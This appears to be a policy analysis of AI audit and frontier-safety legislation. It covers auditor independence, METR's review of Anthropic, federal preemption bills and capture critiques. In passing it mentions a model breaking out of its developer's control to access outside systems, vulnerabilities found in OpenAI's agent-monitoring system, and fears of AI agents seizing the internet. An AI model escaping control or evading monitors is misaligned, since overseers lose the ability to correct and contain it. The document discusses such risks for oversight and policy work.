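The threat of a lawsuit can discourage a company from publishing an audit. In New York City, an employer that withheld a bad audit risked fines of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more. Similarly, Illinois's penalties of at most $3 million per violation might not persuade a frontier lab to publish a report that could help plaintiffs win billions. Stronger liability would therefore make compulsory audits more useful only if withholding a bad report cost the company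 more than publishing it.

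## Whether auditors can be independent, competent and well informed

Illinois will let each large AI company choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor that reports a serious breach may lose the client. If a small audit firm has three clients that each pay it $1 million a year, a damaging report about one could cost it a third of its income, and the other two might look for a more lenient auditor. The firm can avoid this without lying by deciding that a skipped test was not a "material deviation", a judgment that Illinois leaves largely to the auditor. The law forbids a company to tie payment to the results, but the company can hire a different auditor the next year.

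No state has yet required an audit of a frontier developer, so most of the evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from other industries.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were probably skipping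 measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
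- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found 59% of plants above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

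About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because plants under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes support one another. For example, repeat visits would do little if a plant could still choose a lenient auditor.

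### What would carry over to AI

Central payment should be the easiest part to copy. New York and Illinois already charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their laws, so a state could add the auditor's fee to the bill and pay the auditor itself. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even a limited audit of a frontier developer would cost at least $300,000, so if labs in Illinois start buying audits for $50,000, officials should suspect that the auditors are skipping work, as auditors in Gujarat apparently did.

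Random assignment would stop a lab from replacing a critical auditor, but a state would have few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Suppose California had six labs and four qualified auditors, and two of them employed people who had just left the same lab. Only the other two auditors could audit that lab, and it would soon know both of them well. The state might also hesitate to disqualify a bad auditor if it had no replacement.

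Repeat checks would work for some findings. Two teams that measure the same smokestack ten days apart should get similar readings. Similarly, a second AI auditor could rerun a hacking test on a saved copy of the model, or check the logs to see whether a promised test took place. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same safeguards were adequate. This also limits what a state could achieve by paying auditors for accuracy. If the bonus depended only on repeatable results, auditors would have a reason to neglect harder judgments about catastrophic risk.

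Gujarat's plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. An adverse audit in Illinois leads to no automatic penalty, so more truthful audits might change less there unless the attorney general acts on them. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and there are too few frontier developers for a similar experiment.

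### Financial auditing after Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work for the company. A firm in that position could lose far more than its audit fee by angering the client. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. It also required the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years, and made a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

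The act also created a nonprofit oversight board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The board inspects a selection of their past audits, which serves some of the same purpose as the repeat visits in Gujarat.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

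Illinois's ban on financial interests may not cover consulting contracts, and the state has no body that inspects audits. A ban on consulting would be simple to add, but it might deter some specialist firms that earn most of their income by helping labs test models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit funded by donors, accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A company that dislikes METR's findings therefore can't cut its fee. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. AI companies do give it free access to their models, however, and some critics claim that it has ties to Anthropic's investors.

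From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to check that the next one is safe. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is some of the best evidence of what outsiders can learn inside a lab and how much they can then tell the public, although it was not an audit of legal compliance.

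#### Access and findings

METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and data on how much code Anthropic was producing. Its staff also held about 15 interviews on topics set in advance, which excluded especially sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld a few items altogether. These details come from extracts of the assessment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

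METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

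The access made a difference to these findings. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores contradicted that. METR's view of what might slow the research also changed several times as it received more detailed data, so a reviewer with less access or time could easily have reached a different conclusion.

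#### The review of the August risk report

METR also checked a statement in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) that the company did not believe its models had reached the early-warning threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The reviewers had seen a private version of the report and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

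METR published both documents on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests outside review can put useful pressure on a company, although Anthropic had already planned to publish its own analysis. Anthropic also sets the threshold in its own policy, and the August report lists a recent update to it.

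#### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. It let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

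According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep out confidential details that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the exact causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

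The safety reason is plausible, because publishing any method that had greatly sped up Anthropic's research could help competitors speed up too, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. But Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, also had a business interest in keeping such a method secret, and it alone decided what to remove.

Anthropic's stated reason also applies to publishing the evidence, but not to showing it to a government under strict security. An official with the full report could check whether each redaction protected dangerous information or only hid something embarrassing. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Under California's November recommendations, the state would routinely receive auditors' unredacted findings.

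#### What readers can conclude

Readers can be fairly confident that skilled outsiders saw extensive internal evidence and concluded that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The company let METR publish a finding that cast doubt on its own August report, so it probably did not dictate the conclusions.

Readers can't check the 80% figure, because most of the reasoning behind it is missing. They also can't tell whether METR overlooked something that will soon slow the research down. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. It added that it might have overstated the speedup, because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. It might also have understated it, since some growth rates had recently risen further.

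Most of the data came from Anthropic. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR warned that its own methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. There is no sign that Anthropic did so. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and a mandatory audit would also have to work at companies that did not want one.

The terms of these reviews vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication entirely, but it removed nothing. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions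 noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. These are signs of good faith, but a company with a veto can still use it when the findings are worse.

### Pressure that doesn't come from fees

METR still depends on the labs for access. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told California senators about "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the labs and explained that auditors want the labs "to continue to work with us", CalMatters reported. METR lists only five past partners in its pilot risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If one of them stopped cooperating, METR would lose access to a large part of the industry.

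METR's record suggests that it can resist this pressure. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May 2026 and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR's expertise helped it challenge the company, since its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access that August.

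This is encouraging, but it concerns one reviewer and one company. Soft pressure would also be hard to detect, because readers would see only the finished report. A reviewer might describe a weakness as "notable" instead of "serious", or decide not to ask for a document that the company would rather not share.

#### When employees talk to reviewers

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who can tell them what the documents leave out. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

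The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

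The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may have good reason to punish someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with a trusted reviewer. But if employees can't tell which conversations are allowed, cautious ones will say less, whatever the company intended. Outside review of OpenAI continued, and on October 22 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found new vulnerabilities in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents.

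State laws leave gaps in auditors' access to information from employees. SB 53 protects employees who warn of a catastrophic danger, but not when they warn a voluntary evaluator such as METR. Illinois gives its auditors no express right to interview staff.

A state could close the gap by letting employees speak freely to an appointed auditor bound by confidentiality. The auditor could then ask engineers why the company ignored an alert, and they could answer without wondering whether honesty might get them fired. The company would still have a remedy if the auditor leaked what it learned.

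### Comparing the remedies

#### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods make auditors wait before taking a job with a company they have audited, to address the worry that they will go easy on a future employer. California's AB 1405 apparently requires no wait once the audit ends, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley generally requires members of an audit team to wait a year before taking a senior financial job with the client.

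Expertise in frontier AI is scarce, and people move easily among the organizations that have it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind California's "trust but verify" approach, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to CalMatters. There is no evidence that the prospect of such a job influenced his earlier work, but auditors will face similar offers.

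A long ban on auditors taking jobs at labs could discourage the best candidates from becoming auditors. A ban also only delays the reward for joining a lab. If a lab offers to double an auditor's salary, a one-year wait costs the auditor one year of the raise. A waiting period for lab employees who become auditors would reduce the supply of auditors less, because someone who has just left OpenAI could still audit Google while waiting to become eligible to audit OpenAI.

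#### Public funding

If the state pays the auditor, a lab can't threaten to withhold the fee. The cost would be modest. Ten audits a year at $1 million each would total $10 million, which a state could collect from large frontier developers in proportion to their revenue. A dedicated charge would also protect the auditors from ordinary budget cuts.

Donations can serve a similar purpose, as they do for METR. Its $71 million in commitments would pay for about 70 such audits if it spent the money on nothing else. But donors can change their priorities and may have their own views about AI, so a compulsory system should not depend on them.

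Public money would not remove the soft pressure that Saurous described. METR already takes no fees from the labs, but it could lose access. A lab free to choose among several publicly funded auditors could still favor the one that had criticized it least.

#### Assignment by the state

Assigning auditors to developers would stop developers from choosing their own. Assignment was part of the package of audit reforms that worked in Gujarat, so it is better supported by evidence than cooling-off periods are. California's panel has recommended only that the state consider it.

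The main new danger is that officials could assign auditors for political reasons. An official who disliked a company might send it the harshest auditor every year, and a friendly official might send it the most lenient. Drawing at random from the qualified auditors with no conflict of interest would prevent most of this, even if only two or three were eligible. The state could keep each auditor in place for two or three years, to give it time to understand the lab's systems, and then draw again. A fixed term would also give the auditor less reason to please the lab.

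Assigning auditors to labs is only useful if the labs must cooperate. Otherwise, a lab could obstruct an audit by refusing to answer questions, without needing to replace the auditor.

#### Licensing

Licensing mainly addresses competence. A state could require auditors to show that they can get the best performance out of a model, read its training records and protect confidential files. Protecting files matters because attackers target auditors too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had separately probed its systems, though METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

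Licensing does less to keep auditors honest. Gujarat's auditors were certified professionals who could lose their certificates for false reports, and they still misreported more than a quarter of their readings. The threat of losing a license has little effect unless someone regularly checks the auditors' work. In a market with four AI auditors, the state also needs penalties less severe than closing one down, such as fines, a repeat audit at the auditor's expense, or a year without new assignments.

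Assignment, central payment and spot checks look like the strongest combination for a first system, with licensing to keep out auditors who lack the necessary skills. A short cooling-off period would also help. But these measures would not have let readers see more of METR's evidence about Anthropic. That would take a separate rule on redactions, under which the lab would give the state the full report and a public official with suitable security clearance would rule on any redaction the auditor disputed.

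## Federal proposals that would override or replace the state laws

Congress could replace the California, New York and Illinois laws with a federal statute. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, an effect known as preemption. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject. Even if Congress does not do so, a court can set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one.

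If Congress required labs to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the law did not mention the states, a court would probably uphold California's 15-day deadline, because a lab could meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. If the law instead barred states from regulating incident reports, California could not enforce any deadline, even one shorter than 72 hours.

A president can't override state AI laws by executive order. The president can use an order to direct how federal agencies use their existing powers, but no statute gives the president a general power to cancel those laws.

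### The December 2025 order and the lawsuits

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

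The order therefore works through lawsuits and funding. The task force has to convince a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, so the task force would have to rely mainly on constitutional arguments against the three state laws, such as the claim that compulsory disclosure violates free speech rights.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which is not a frontier model law, was an early target of lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one based on notices to the public, so the government's legal theory went untested. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change. Broadband Breakfast describes no suit against the California, New York or Illinois laws.

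In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement in which it argues that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A court would not have to accept the commission's view.

### One national rule or several state laws

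Attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws have also failed so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to preempt them through the annual defense bill failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Supporters of a national rule say companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different laws. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that such a patchwork could make the country fall behind China. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued at a panel on December 1, 2026, that inconsistent rules burden small businesses the most.

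CCIA has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is also little help in assessing frontier laws. CCIA's November 2025 analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted that year, and SB 53 was the only frontier transparency law any state had enacted by then.

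The argument that state laws create a patchwork is fairly weak for the three frontier laws, which share most of their definitions and exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. A better reason for a national rule is that a pandemic or a cyberattack would cross state borders. The federal government also knows far more about weapons than any state does. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill failed in February, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

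But Fiefia also argued that states acted because Congress had not, and that states can test approaches for Congress to copy. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of removing them.

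The leading federal bill supports the argument for state experiments because it could draw on lessons from two earlier state laws. It repeats much of the Illinois audit clause and omits the injury condition in SB 53 that let OpenAI avoid reporting the Hugging Face attack.

### The main federal proposals

That bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. The June draft would have placed a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models.

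Sources disagree about when the FRONTIER Act was introduced. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says it was a Tuesday, which would be July 21. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gives Thursday, July 23. The bill text carries a July 22 timestamp, so July 23 is more likely.

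Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, makes recommendations but leaves some choices open. The company then turned the recommendations into a draft bill and shared it privately with congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | An independent evaluator reviews the developer's models and risk reports | Yearly compliance audits; the largest companies also need ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO | Periodic reviews by evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no license |
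| Power to block a model | A range of options, including fines and bans on release | The commerce secretary can suspend a model immediately | The Commerce Department must ask a federal judge |
| Rulemaking | Yearly review of which developers the law covers, with a possible wider role | The Commerce Department must set minimum standards for frameworks and auditors | Almost none |
| Preemption | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Blocks state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Blocks state rules on the same subjects and, critics say, state orders to suspend a model |

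#### Audits

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "large frontier developer" differently from the state laws. A company qualifies if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending over that period would need an audit under the bill but not under the Illinois law.

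Each year, a federal auditor would check whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework, the same test as in Illinois. Unlike the Illinois audit, the federal audit would not cover transparency reports or misleading statements. But the federal auditor would have access to the company's "personnel" and "systems" as well as its documents, which would close one of the main gaps in the Illinois law.

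Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including those for models used only in-house. At least every six months, it would send its full report to the government and the company at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

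The test for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model would pass a simple comparison, though many people would refuse that gamble. At a 6% chance, the expected harm would be $60 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely enough to rely on the result.

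Anthropic's June framework would have the evaluator publish its own review of the company's risk report and say whether the redactions were appropriate. To discourage companies from shopping for lenient evaluators, it suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The October draft reportedly leaves out these protections and lets companies pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

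Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose comments thezvi reproduces, liked that the draft would keep auditors employed continuously and give them better access to information. But Bullock warned that without licenses, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The pollution audits in Gujarat support this worry, but auditors there misreported despite having licenses, so a license alone would probably not be enough.

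#### Blocking a dangerous model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The secretary would normally warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both steps in an emergency.

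Suppose the secretary suspends a model on March 1. The company has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The first order must end by April 15. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. That order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and someone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

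Courts could hear constitutional claims against the first order but could not otherwise review it until the secretary issued a final one. A mistaken order could therefore keep a safe model offline for more than six weeks. California's November plan would also let an order take effect immediately, but the company could go straight to a judge.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit federal power by making this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The federal government acted without such a procedure in June, when it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

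Anthropic's draft would have a judge decide from the start whether to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to apply to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

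The June framework was broader. One of its options would let an agency seek a ban on further releases if a company had not completed a required evaluation or had given the evaluator too little time or access. The agency would not first have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

#### Rulemaking

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and require it to review them every year. This would address the problem that companies in California and Illinois can write weak promises and keep them. The department would also write the licensing rules for IVOs.

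But the department could only raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, so it could not lower the compute threshold as training became more efficient. Anthropic's framework suggests that a test based on a model's capabilities may eventually make more sense.

Bullock called the rulemaking power in Anthropic's draft "almost nonexistent", but also saw a possible reason for limiting both this power and the power to shut down models: a president hostile to a particular lab could abuse them.

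#### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the core of the three state laws. A state might argue that the bill does not preempt duties already in force when it passes, because they are not "new." Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for the preemption.

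California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, since the bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers. The state could also keep rules that protect children. The bill would block the state's plan for compulsory verification. It might not block the proposed power to order an emergency shutdown, because that power is not clearly a rule about disclosure, audits or reports.

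The public would gain some protections and lose others. A developer would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill bans false statements only when a company knowingly makes them in its transparency reports, whereas SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. ARI points out that the bill also gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations.

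On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would turn the bill into a "floor", meaning it would override only state laws that are less protective. Deadlines are easy to compare, since 72 hours is plainly stricter than 15 days, but audits are harder. The Illinois audit covers more of a company's duties, while the federal one gives the auditor more access, so a court might struggle to decide which is more protective.

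### Objections to Anthropic's draft and the company's reply

In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law at least matched the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that the draft failed this test because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. Bores is right that the draft is weaker on the power to block models. The framework did allow lawmakers to begin with a lighter approach, but it did not offer preemption in return.

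Nathan Calvin of Encode objected most to how two parts of the draft would work together. One appears designed to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The other would make it difficult for the federal government to suspend the model. According to Calvin, the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and a judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin concluded that the bill would protect people less than existing law does.

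This is a serious objection. If a lab refused to stop an agent that was attacking hospitals, a state judge might be able to act under the state's general laws while federal officials were still preparing their case. If Calvin is reading the draft correctly, the judge would lose that power.

Other critics saw the draft as a sign that Anthropic was putting its business interests ahead of safety. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected instead that Anthropic's lower threshold for covered models could hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

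Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on October 18 that the preemption wording was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. In the full statement, which thezvi reproduces, Cimino said the new text would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said Anthropic would also reconsider the risk threshold and look for ways to stop evaluator shopping.

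Cimino defended involving a court as a guard against abuse but agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power. Cimino pointed out that the draft lets a court halt a model's internal use and requires a report when a model breaks out and accesses outside systems. Both changes are direct responses to the Hugging Face attack. The June framework had kept SB 53's rule that a loss of control must be reported only if it causes injury.

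The promised revision could address part of Calvin's objection, depending on its wording. It would not by itself make it easier for the federal government to stop a model.

### The White House accord and its auditors

The Trump administration has also sought voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

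These auditors could start work a year before any auditor in Illinois. But the companies must hire them a month before the standards are due, so a company may have to choose an auditor without knowing exactly what it will check. The Illinois statute already lists what the auditor must examine and report.

The bigger difference is that Illinois can penalize a company that doesn't cooperate. It requires every large frontier developer to have an audit and publish a redacted copy, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The accord binds only the companies that signed it, and one that dismissed its auditor would break its commitment without violating a statute. The accord also can't preempt state law, so a company that hires an auditor under it will still have to meet the Illinois requirement in 2028. The same auditor could perhaps do both audits if it met the Illinois rules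 on competence and financial ties.

### Amodei's principles and the status of the bills

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for stronger measures than those in the company's October draft. He urged the industry to slow down in "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. CNA reports that he feared AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" in six months to a year. Cimino said in October that these ideas were too new for the draft bill.

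Amodei set out principles for legislation in a second essay in late November. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that a lab that finishes a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

The power to block training would let the government act before a dangerous model existed. Under the October draft, the government would have to prove that an existing model posed an imminent danger. The essay only sets out principles, so lawmakers would still have to decide who could block a training run and on what evidence.

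As of early December 2026, the federal proposals stood as follows:

- **FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925):** In the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build new models. As of November 29, Trahan had not released its full text.
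- **Great American AI Act:** Split into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
- **Anthropic's draft bill:** Still "an early, private draft" on November 5, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The company has promised a revision.
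- **Amodei's principles:** Not yet in the form of a bill.
- **Senate bill on catastrophic risk:** Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were working on a text in September but had not released it, Semafor reported.

Supporters of any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, which makes a federal minimum standard more likely than a ban on stricter state laws. But they will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto a bill that left the strictest state laws in place.

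## The regulatory capture accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI testified for the Illinois audit law, and both now want federal rules. Critics say the companies support regulation because it benefits them. The best-known critic is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers.

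The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The favors they seek from the state include subsidies, fixed prices and, most relevant to this dispute, control over the entry of new rivals.

In 1983, another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how such rules win public support. Baptists backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from them because legal shops had to close that day. In AI policy, safety groups would be the Baptists, and a lab that expected to profit from the rules would be the bootlegger. The comparison helps explain why a law passes, but it can't show whether the law is good.

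Critics of the labs make three different accusations:

- The labs want rules that keep rivals out.
- The auditors or regulators would come from the labs' own circle.
- The labs want weak rules in order to head off strong ones.

Opponents of regulation make the first two. The third comes mostly from safety advocates who want stricter laws.

### How Sacks's argument developed

In May 2025, Sacks said on a podcast that it was legitimate to worry about superintelligence or mass job losses. But he thought Anthropic was exaggerating these dangers and had "an agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

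Sacks made the accusation explicit on October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. SB 53 is a poor example of such damage because its heaviest duties don't apply to start-ups below the revenue threshold.

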